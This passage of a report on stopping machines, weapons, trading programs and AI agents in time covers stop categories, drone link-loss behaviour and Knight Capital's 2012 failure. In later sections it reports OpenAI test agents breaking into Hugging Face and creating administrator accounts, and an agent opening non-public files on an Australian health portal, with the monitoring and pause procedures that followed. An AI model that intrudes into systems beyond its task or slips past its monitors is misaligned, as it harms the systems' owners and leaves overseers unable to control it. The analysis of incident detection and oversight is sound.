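When a system fails this test, its designers can make it wait longer before it strikes, or the unit can give each supervisor fewer systems. Either change calls for a new test. If people still cannot stop the system in time, the assessor should record that the stop button offers no protection against that event. The commander then has to rule the event out before activation or not use the system there.

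## How to build a stop that works

A supervisor's stop command can fail even when it is given in time, either because it never reaches the system or because the system has no safe way to end what it is doing. Factory engineers have worked on this problem for decades under easier conditions, since most of their machines stay in one place and are usually safe once they stop moving.

### Three ways to stop a machine

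IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The definitions below follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last column adds each category's main weakness.

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The machine may coast, and a load that needs power to stay up may fall |
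| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The controls have to work until it stops |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | A fault could set it moving again |

The quickest way to stop a machine may need power, so cutting the power immediately is not always safest. A heavy grinding wheel might take a minute to coast to a stop with the power off, but five seconds if its motor brakes it. Category 1 therefore suits the wheel, unless the fault is in the motor's controls. In that case, only cutting the power is sure to stop the motor driving the wheel. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may use category 2 only to change a machine's operating mode, not to stop it in case of danger.

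### Turning stopping time into distance

Someone may reach a machine before it has come to rest. ISO 13855, the standard for placing safety devices around machines, turns the stopping time into a distance. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks one. Under the formula in the standard's older edition, the curtain has to stand at least this far from the danger:

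S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from breaking the beam until the danger ends. C allows for how far a hand can get past the curtain before it triggers the stop. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a stopping time of 0.5 s, the person covers 0.8 m, so the curtain must be 0.8 m plus C from the danger.

The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps this principle but splits the allowance into two terms. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z in its guide *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. DDS is the new name for C, as Controls Drives Automation explains, and Z covers factors such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

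If the machine is also moving, the formula adds the distance it travels while stopping. A vehicle at 2 m/s that responds in 0.1 s and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.6 s and 0.7 m to stop. A person walking towards it covers another 0.96 m in that time. The vehicle's sensor therefore has to detect the person at least 1.66 m away, plus the allowances.

T includes no human reaction time, because the curtain triggers the stop by itself. If a supervisor had to trigger it and took the 23 seconds from the earlier example, the curtain would have to be 37 m away.

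The standard covers people aged 14 and over who are walking or reaching, but not running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in half a second, more than three times the 0.8 m that the formula allows for a walker.

The same calculation shows how far from the target a weapon's sensor would have to recognise civilians. Suppose the weapon may strike at any moment, has a stopping time of 23 seconds, and can injure people within 50 metres of the target. Using 50 metres in place of C, the sensor would have to recognise someone walking 87 metres from the target, and a car moving at 40 km/h more than 300 metres from it.

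### What the European Union will require of autonomous machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) makes much of this engineering practice compulsory for machinery on the EU market from 20 January 2027. It excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police use, so it can serve only as a model for them. For mobile machines that work without constant attention from an operator, the main requirements are:

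- The machine must work inside a protected enclosure, or detect people, animals and obstacles near it, or both.
- Where a remote supervisor is relevant, that person must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and alerts about dangerous situations.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position.
- The machine must be unable to operate while this supervisory function is inactive.
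- The control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders.

Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. Under the regulation, they must back up other safeguards, not replace them. Manufacturers may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

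One provision allows the supervisor's remote actions, including stopping the machine, only while the supervisor can see the machine's working area. Taken literally, this blocks a remote stop when the camera fails. That may be tolerable for a machine that detects people by itself, but it would be a mistake in a weapon, because a commander whose screen has gone blank needs the stop more than before.

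Some of the details may still change. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from August, still gives January 2027 as the regulation's start date. It adds that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules.

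### What stopping means in the air

"Stop" can mean several different things for a flying weapon, and each leaves something behind. A category 0 stop, for example, would make the weapon crash with its warhead on board.

| Kind of stop | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The weapon flies back | An armed weapon that the crew has to make safe |
| Diversion | The weapon goes to another target or to empty ground | An explosion or a wreck somewhere else |
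| Suspension | The weapon breaks off and keeps flying | A live weapon, and an authorisation that continues to age |
| Self-destruction | The weapon blows itself up | Falling fragments |
| Self-neutralisation | A built-in mechanism makes the weapon inoperable | An intact body with explosive in it |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | The same, with no extra mechanism that could fail |

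The last three terms come from Amended Protocol II, the treaty on land mines. A mine stays where it is when its battery dies, but a drone comes down on whatever is underneath, so a designer who borrows these mechanisms for a drone also has to decide where it will land.

Suspension is the airborne version of a category 2 stop, since the weapon stays ready to attack. AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" function for its Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, that lets the operator break off an attack and choose again. Soldiers don't normally recover the smallest model for reuse, so a wave-off doesn't settle where its warhead ends up. Newer Tomahawks allow diversion, because operators can redirect them by satellite link. The British-French cruise missile Storm Shadow can reportedly divert itself to a planned crash site if it fails to recognise its target and the risk to civilians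 is high.

### The last moment to stop

The last moment to stop is the latest time an intervention can still prevent the effect. A designer finds it by working backwards from the effect. In the earlier example it was 14:55:12, three seconds before the strike.

Diverting a fast missile takes longer. Suppose a cruise missile flying at 880 km/h has to miss a school by 500 metres and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. The turn takes about seven seconds, so it has to begin roughly 1.7 km from the school. If the command takes another two seconds, the last moment to divert the missile is about nine seconds before impact.

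Disarming the warhead might still be possible five seconds later. About a tonne of metal would still hit the school at 880 km/h, which could kill people in one or two classrooms but probably not in the whole building. A weapon can thus have several deadlines for intervening, and intervening at a later one prevents less of the harm.

An operator may have only seconds to stop an attack. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, a crew member was steering a bomb by video towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia when a passenger train came into view. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said less than a second remained, too little time to steer the bomb away. A critic argued that NATO had shown the video at several times its real speed. The committee that later reviewed the campaign for the war crimes prosecutor thought the crew member had less than seven or eight seconds to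 react, even on the critic's figures.

At least ten people died. The crew then fired a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. The last moment to stop the first bomb, whatever the true figure, had little bearing on the second, which the crew could have kept on the aircraft.

### When stopping does more harm

The earlier rule for deciding when to stop assumed that a stop does no harm if the operation has gone wrong. In the air, the stop itself may hurt somebody. If D is the expected harm from stopping, the rule becomes:

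p > (B + D)/(B + H)

As before, p is the probability that the operation has become wrong, B is the benefit lost by stopping a sound one, and H is the harm of continuing a wrong one. D is the harm caused by stopping itself. With H at nine times B and no D, stopping was worthwhile when p was above 10%. If D is four times B, for example because the weapon is over a town, that threshold rises to 50%. Once D is as large as H, stopping is not worthwhile at any probability.

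D can change quickly. A drone flying at 50 m/s crosses a kilometre of houses in 20 seconds. If the target lies well beyond the town, the commander can order the stop at once and have the weapon carry it out when it is over the fields. The EU's rule for factories similarly requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

Requiring a stop in every weapon can also cause harm. CNAS argues that such a policy could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that hurt more bystanders. Its example is the CBU-105, whose 40 small warheads attack within seconds of their release. Supervising each warhead separately would take 40 people. This is a good argument against a stop in every warhead, but a weaker one against a stop in the dispenser, which has to fly to the area before it opens.

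### What a weapon does when it loses its link

A stop command cannot reach a weapon once the link has failed, so the designer has to choose in advance what the weapon will do if that happens. The EU requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. A flying weapon can return, hold, disarm itself or continue under the old authorisation.

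**Return** suits a reusable drone with enough fuel. A jammer that blocks the link often blocks satellite navigation too, so the drone may not find its way back, but this is becoming less of a problem. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Russian drones can navigate towards targets using stored pictures of the terrain. A drone that can do this could presumably also find its way home. It would still arrive armed, and an enemy could follow it to its crew.

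**Hold** means circling until the link comes back. It works well if a hill has blocked the signal for half a minute, but badly against a jammer that stays on, because the weapon burns fuel and is exposed to enemy fire. The 14:00 survey also gets more out of date while the weapon circles, so somebody should look at the area again before the attack resumes.

**Disarm** does the most to protect people near the target, if the weapon comes down somewhere empty. But an enemy with a jammer can then switch the weapon off, and may recover information from the wreck. Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). An army whose weapons come down intact should expect the enemy to read whatever is stored in them, including the code that handles stop commands.

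Many drones in Ukraine now **continue** their attack if they lose contact with the operator. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays a Business Insider report, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. A person selects and marks the target on the screen, and software then follows it. If jamming cuts the video or the command link during the last seconds, the drone still completes the attack. Zhluktenko calls this quite useful because operators often lose the signal just before impact. The signal can also drop without jamming. For example, the Hornet, a strike drone with a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection in a steep dive.

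#### How long the drone flies without a link

The case for continuing depends on how long the last contact was before the strike. With two civilians an hour entering the area, these are the chances that someone enters after the link fails:

| When the link fails | Chance that someone enters before the strike |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds before the strike | 0.3% |
| 167 seconds before (5 km away at 30 m/s) | 9% |
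| 25 minutes before | 57% |

Nobody can recall the drone in its last five seconds, so for that time it is much like a shell. A drone that loses its link at 14:30 and strikes at 14:55 is in the same position as the searching weapon, even if its software is identical. The second row shows that the enemy partly controls the result, since a stronger jammer cuts the link farther from the target.

A designer could therefore limit how long a drone may continue after its link fails. At a 1% tolerance and two arrivals an hour, that limit is 18 seconds. If the link fails within 18 seconds of impact, the drone continues to the target a person chose. If it fails earlier, the drone disarms itself or turns back. Ukraine's commanders might reject this limit where Russian jammers have a long reach, because many of their attacks would fail. They could argue that civilians are rarely near soldiers at the front,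 which would justify a longer limit there but not over a town.

The reporting also describes longer flights without a link. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked bombers at Russian air bases. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying the same Business Insider report, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and activated their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. A military aircraft on an air base is a much easier case than a lorry in a village, because its status hardly changes and few civilians walk past it. In a street, the same behaviour would depend entirely on old information about who was there.

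Some drones may have no control link at all. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* that Ukrainians found a Russian Molniya strike drone with a camera and a computer but without the usual control antenna. The claim comes from an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, the same man who described the Geran's navigation, and one wreck does not show how common such drones are. If he is right, its crew could not have called it off after launch by the usual means. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield largely keeps a person in the loop, but an analyst in one Ukrainian regiment is unlikely to know about all Russian drones.

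### A stop that fails along with the system

Suppose a weapon's controls fail in one operation in 1,000, and its stop fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen once in a million operations. But if the stop command goes through the same computer as everything else, and a tenth of the control failures are failures of that computer, the weapon goes out of control with no working stop about once in 10,000 operations, or 100 times as often.

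The EU's regulation requires self-propelled machines to have an emergency brake with fully independent controls where safety demands it. The equivalent in a weapon might be a separate timer with its own battery that can cut the firing circuit. It should work like the brakes on a train, which come on when the air pressure drops. The warhead should need a steady signal to stay armed, so that a broken wire disarms it. If the timer had to send a signal to disarm the warhead, a broken wire could leave it armed.

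### Forged and blocked commands

Factory emergency stop buttons are designed so that anyone can press them. If a weapon worked the same way, an enemy could stop it without shooting it down. The weapon therefore has to check that a stop command is genuine, usually with a secret code.

A short authentication code gives almost no protection against forged stop commands. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit codes, and an enemy who can send 1,000 guesses a second can try them all in 66 seconds. Trying every 64-bit code at that rate would take almost 600 million years. The enemy might instead record a genuine stop command and replay it the next day, so the code has to change with each message. Each weapon should also have its own key, because otherwise an enemy who captured one drone could use its key to stop the whole fleet.

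These checks can block a genuine stop command. If the supervisor's equipment has the wrong key or the clocks have drifted apart, the weapon rejects the command and strikes. A forged stop wastes a weapon, but a forged order to resume or change target could kill people, so it makes sense to demand stronger proof for those orders than for a stop.

Codes that prevent forged commands do not help against jamming, because a jammer only has to block the stop command. When the signal is jammed, the weapon can still be stopped only if its authorisation expires without renewal or if it disarms by default.

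### Testing the stop

A stop can break without anyone noticing, since nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Suppose a hidden fault disables it once every ten years on average. If staff test it every month and repair any fault at once, it is out of order about 0.4% of the time. With yearly tests, that rises to about 5%. If nobody ever tests it, it has a 63% chance of failing within ten years.

A stop has to be tested in conditions that resemble the emergency. A press that stops in 0.4 seconds when empty may take longer with a full load and worn brakes. Testing the Hornet's link only in level flight would not show whether it works in the steep dive, when a last-second stop matters most. A weapon should be tested at its longest range, with a low battery, under active jamming and with as many weapons in the air as the unit plans to fly.

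According to Pilz's guide, engineers measure a machine's stopping time ten times and use the highest result. This is more cautious than using the average, but if conditions stay the same, the next stop still has a one in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten. This is one reason the formula has further allowances.

A report of a stop test should give a time, a success rate, a confidence level and the conditions, not just a pass. For example, a tester could report that the weapon broke off within three seconds of the command in at least 99% of attempts, with 95% confidence, at 20 km and under jamming. As in the test of supervisors, that claim needs 299 trials without a failure, and a 99.9% success rate at the same confidence would need 2,995. If two of 100 tests fail, the observed success rate is 98%, but the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 94%.

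Destroying 2,995 missiles to test a self-destruct mechanism is impractical, but engineers can test the parts of a stop separately and multiply their success rates, as long as the parts fail independently. If the link works 90% of the time, the mechanism works 99% of the time and the supervisor acts in time in 95% of cases, the whole stop works about 85% of the time. A better mechanism could add at most one percentage point to that figure, so the money would be better spent on the link.

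## How to stop trading programs and AI agents in time

A trading program usually runs on its owner's servers, so a stop command doesn't have to get past hills or jammers, and the owner can cut the program's connection to the market almost at once. The difficulty is that the program can do a lot before anyone decides to stop it.

A program that sends an order every millisecond sends 18,000 orders in the 18 seconds that the weapon's supervisor needed to notice, understand and decide. Because software is easy to copy, a company may also run thousands of copies of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Stopping one copy leaves the others running. The harm may also be harder to see than the crater left by a strike, since a file looks the same after a program has opened it without permission. For these reasons, detection usually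 takes most of the stopping time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs its failure.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router used a counter to stop sending the smaller orders once the exchanges had filled the customer's order.

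| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using the old function but leaves it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new software on seven of eight servers and misses the last |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system sends the first of 97 e-mails about an error |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without end |
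| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so the eighth server started that function, which no longer had its counter. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

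The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes' warning before trading began, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

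The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

| Stopped after | Unwanted positions | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds (automatic limit) | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| 23 seconds (the weapon supervisor's stopping time) | $57 million | $4 million |
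| 45 minutes (what happened) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes that the loss grew in proportion to the positions. Even so, a person with ordinary reaction times could have prevented about 99% of the loss, given a clear alarm and permission to disconnect the router.

Knight tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started the old function too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

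Under the cost rule for stopping, Knight should have disconnected even at a low probability of a serious fault. Suppose a needless ten-minute disconnection would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Ten more minutes of the fault cost about $100 million on average, so disconnecting was worthwhile as soon as the chance of a serious fault exceeded 1%, even if nobody knew the cause.

Knight had also had a warning about old data in October 2011. After it tested its recovery systems over a weekend, one desk kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and made other changes to that system, but it still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

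### Limits on trading programs

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure, was already in force. It requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

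Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider in that review what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been enough in Knight's case.

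The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more explicit about stopping:

- A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to.
- Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.
- After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

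The last requirement works like an authorisation that expires after a set number of actions instead of minutes, which suits software better. A three-minute limit would have allowed Knight's router to make about 270,000 trades, while a limit of 1,000 trades would have stopped it in under a second.

Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. It can also leave a firm exposed if the program had bought shares and was about to sell a matching contract to offset the risk. The firm therefore needs a plan for the positions that remain after the stop.

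### How a trading halt buys time

When a firm stops its own program, the market keeps moving, but exchanges can halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

During a halt, traders can find out whether a rumour is true or a program is broken, and nobody can trade on the old price while they check. A halt is like having the searching weapon circle without attacking. But news keeps arriving, so the first price after the halt may be far from the last one before it.

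Very short pauses can help too. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose when trading resumed. The pause allowed more buyers to come forward, but five seconds is too short to investigate a crash, so it probably didn't help by giving people time to think.

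A badly chosen threshold can make a market fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Traders who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the second threshold. Both halts took effect on two of the first four trading days, and on the second occasion the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the scheme.

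An index is also unsuitable for detecting a fault like Knight's. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, but a few dozen stocks may hardly affect an index of 500. Since 2013, US exchanges have also paused trading in individual shares, normally for five minutes, when the price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

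In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
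| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

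OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended. By then, stopping the agents could only prevent further harm. Containment began within about a day of the 19 July alert, so detection took about eight of the nine days.

Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could, but did not know what they had done. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident when it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. If agents carried a mark that identified their operator, a victim would know whom to call, but the mark would not be reliable if an agent could remove it.

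A person could hardly have followed the agents action by action. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. A reviewer who needed 18 seconds for each would have been busy more than 80% of the time, day and night. The actions also came from many agents in parallel. Willison relays a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the attack.

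The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI started new tests on 8 July. But OpenAI might have prevented it by investigating the alert and treating it as a reason to pause all such tests. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff on call cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At July's average pace, the agents would take about 160 actions in that hour. The procedure would be far too slow for a trading program, since Knight's router did all its damage in less than an hour.

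The more important change is that uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June the test continued. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is enough time even for the full hour's procedure. However, it made that estimate after learning what the monitors had to look for.

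### The Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates in Australian time, based on documents tabled in parliament.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
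| Until OpenAI e-mailed the agency responsible, on 10 September | About 29 days |
| Until the agency read the e-mail, on 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| Until the agency took the portal offline, on 15 September | 4 days |

The sequence took about 88 days, and detection took around 60% of that time. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident. The government's systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to find out why.

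OpenAI said it waited the next 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A short warning on 12 August could have cut the total delay to about two months. The e-mail went to an inbox that the agency checked once a day. Staff found it 35.5 hours after it arrived, but checks at least every 24 hours should have found it sooner, so they either skipped a check or overlooked the message.

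Stopping the agent would have been useless by August because it had finished with the portal within about an hour. But the weakness in the portal remained, and another agent or a criminal could have used it until the agency took the site offline. The delay therefore mattered even though OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. For harm like this, an assessor has to measure both the time until the system stops and the time until nobody can repeat what it did.

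### The stop procedure in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for people to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

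- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

The first two items address the problem at Knight better than the stop button does, because Knight's staff could already disconnect the router. Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time, and the Act does not define a safe state. A provider could therefore install a button that stops the system instantly, even if people would take two months to notice the harm.

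The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 places no duty on the makers of autonomous weapons. It also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI ran the agents in both 2026 incidents internally, and a company could argue that the exemption covers such internal use. But when agents reach other people's systems, the distinction between testing and real use may mean little in practice.

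### When an agent stops halfway

A machine is usually safe once it stops, but stopping an AI agent partway through a task may cause problems that finishing the task, or never starting it, would have avoided. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database, copying each one and then deleting the original. Someone stops it after it has copied record 600 but before it deletes the original. The company has 599 records in the new database only, 400 in the old one only, and one in both. An employee who searches only one of the databases may wrongly conclude that a customer does not exist.

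An operator could halt the agent in three ways, based on the stop categories for machines. Ending its process at once, like cutting a machine's power, leaves the duplicate in place and the records split between two databases. A controlled stop would let the agent delete the duplicate and note where it stopped before losing its access, but the records would still be split. Pausing the agent without removing its access makes it easy to resume, but a fault could restart it.

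Database transactions solve part of this problem by grouping several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent is halted before the transaction finishes, the database discards the unfinished changes. A transaction cannot take back an e-mail or a payment to another bank, so whether it is safe to stop the agent depends on its last action.

| Last action before the halt | What remains | What staff can do |
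|---|---|---|
| Opened a confidential file | The agent may have copied its contents | Find and delete the copies |
| Changed a record | A half-finished change | Restore the earlier version |
| Sent a payment | The money has left the account | Ask for a refund |
| Started another program | The other program keeps running | Stop it separately |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Stopping every agent would have left those accounts in place. A complete stop should therefore also disable the agent's passwords, cancel its scheduled jobs and end any programs it has started. Keeping a list of these outside the agent's control would save staff from searching for them during an emergency.

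A designer can also give people more time to stop an action. If a company holds every payment for ten minutes before sending it, a supervisor has ten minutes to cancel a wrong one. Holding every step for that long would make the agent almost useless, so it makes sense to delay only the actions that staff cannot reverse. The delay helps only if somebody can detect the mistake during those ten minutes.

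Restarting a paused agent requires a separate judgement. IT Brief New Zealand reports that at OpenAI, a monitor can pause an agent's session, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether it may continue. Other people may change the files the agent was using while it waits, so it should read them again before it resumes. The user may also need to repeat the original limits, because OpenAI found that its model remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks.

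When something goes wrong, staff often return to the last version of a system that worked, treating it as a safe state. Knight's staff did this when they removed the new software, but the incoming orders had changed since the old function was last used. A company has to test an earlier version with current orders, data and connected programs before relying on it as a safe state.

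## What states have agreed and still dispute

No treaty yet requires a stop procedure for autonomous weapons, and the EU's AI Act does not cover weapons. The closest thing to such a requirement is a set of clauses drafted between 2024 and 2026 by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group decides by consensus, so each clause had to be acceptable both to states that want a binding treaty and to states that see no need for new rules.

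### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records the wording on which the group had provisionally agreed by 18 December. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the UN's term.) Under this draft, states should ensure human judgement and control, suited to the context, through measures that include the following:

- Those responsible for the weapon's use should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
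- People should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.

"And/or" lets a state choose, so a weapon that nobody can call back complies as long as it ends its own operation at some point. The weapon in the example would comply if it had no link but did have a timer that destroys it at 15:20, even though nobody could prevent a mistaken strike at 14:55. It would not comply if the clause said "and".

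An enemy can jam a link, which is a reason to allow the alternative. But the draft allows it even when a link would work, whereas the ICRC accepts it only where human supervision is not feasible.

The draft doesn't define "timely" either. A stopping time of 23 seconds is timely if the weapon waits 30 seconds before it strikes, but not if it waits 15. The draft also sets no deadline for self-destruction, so a loitering munition that destroys itself after nine hours would comply. The 1996 rules on mines, by contrast, set periods of 30 and 120 days.

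None of the measures mentions the age of the commander's information. An order to search 4 km² for an hour and strike one vehicle stays within every limit, whether the last survey is 20 minutes or ten years old. Another clause prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. That might rule out relying on the older survey, but a lawyer would still have to argue about when a survey becomes too old to use.

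### What became of the clauses in September 2026

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Unofficial automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that the draft no longer included the limit on the number of engagements by then. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others asked the group to put it back. Without it, a weapon could strike ten times on the basis of one survey and stay within every limit on the list.

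Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" could turn safeguards into options. If the text requires only that users *can* limit the duration, a weapon with a timer complies even if the commander never sets a time limit. The ICRC acknowledged this weakness and said that the measures were a bare minimum and set no maximum area or period. It regarded all of them as necessary, whereas Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted states to be able to respond according to their circumstances.

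The group's 2023 report already listed limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three years later, states were still arguing about whether they had to apply these limits.

On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

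The group adopted its final report by consensus the following night. Officially this happened on 4 September, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock, but Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. It says that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. By its account, the final version:

- removes references to the design and development of the weapons
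- removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- cuts the reference to ethical considerations
- covers only IHL instead of all international law.

The loss of "design and development" matters because a commander can stop a weapon only if its designers have built in a way to do so. "Predictability", which was also lost, was central to Moyes's 2016 case for timely judgement.

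The chair described the text's legal scope differently when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be wider than IHL. If the phrase includes human rights law, it leaves some room for Brehm's argument that a person must be able to withdraw an order when fighting gives way to policing.

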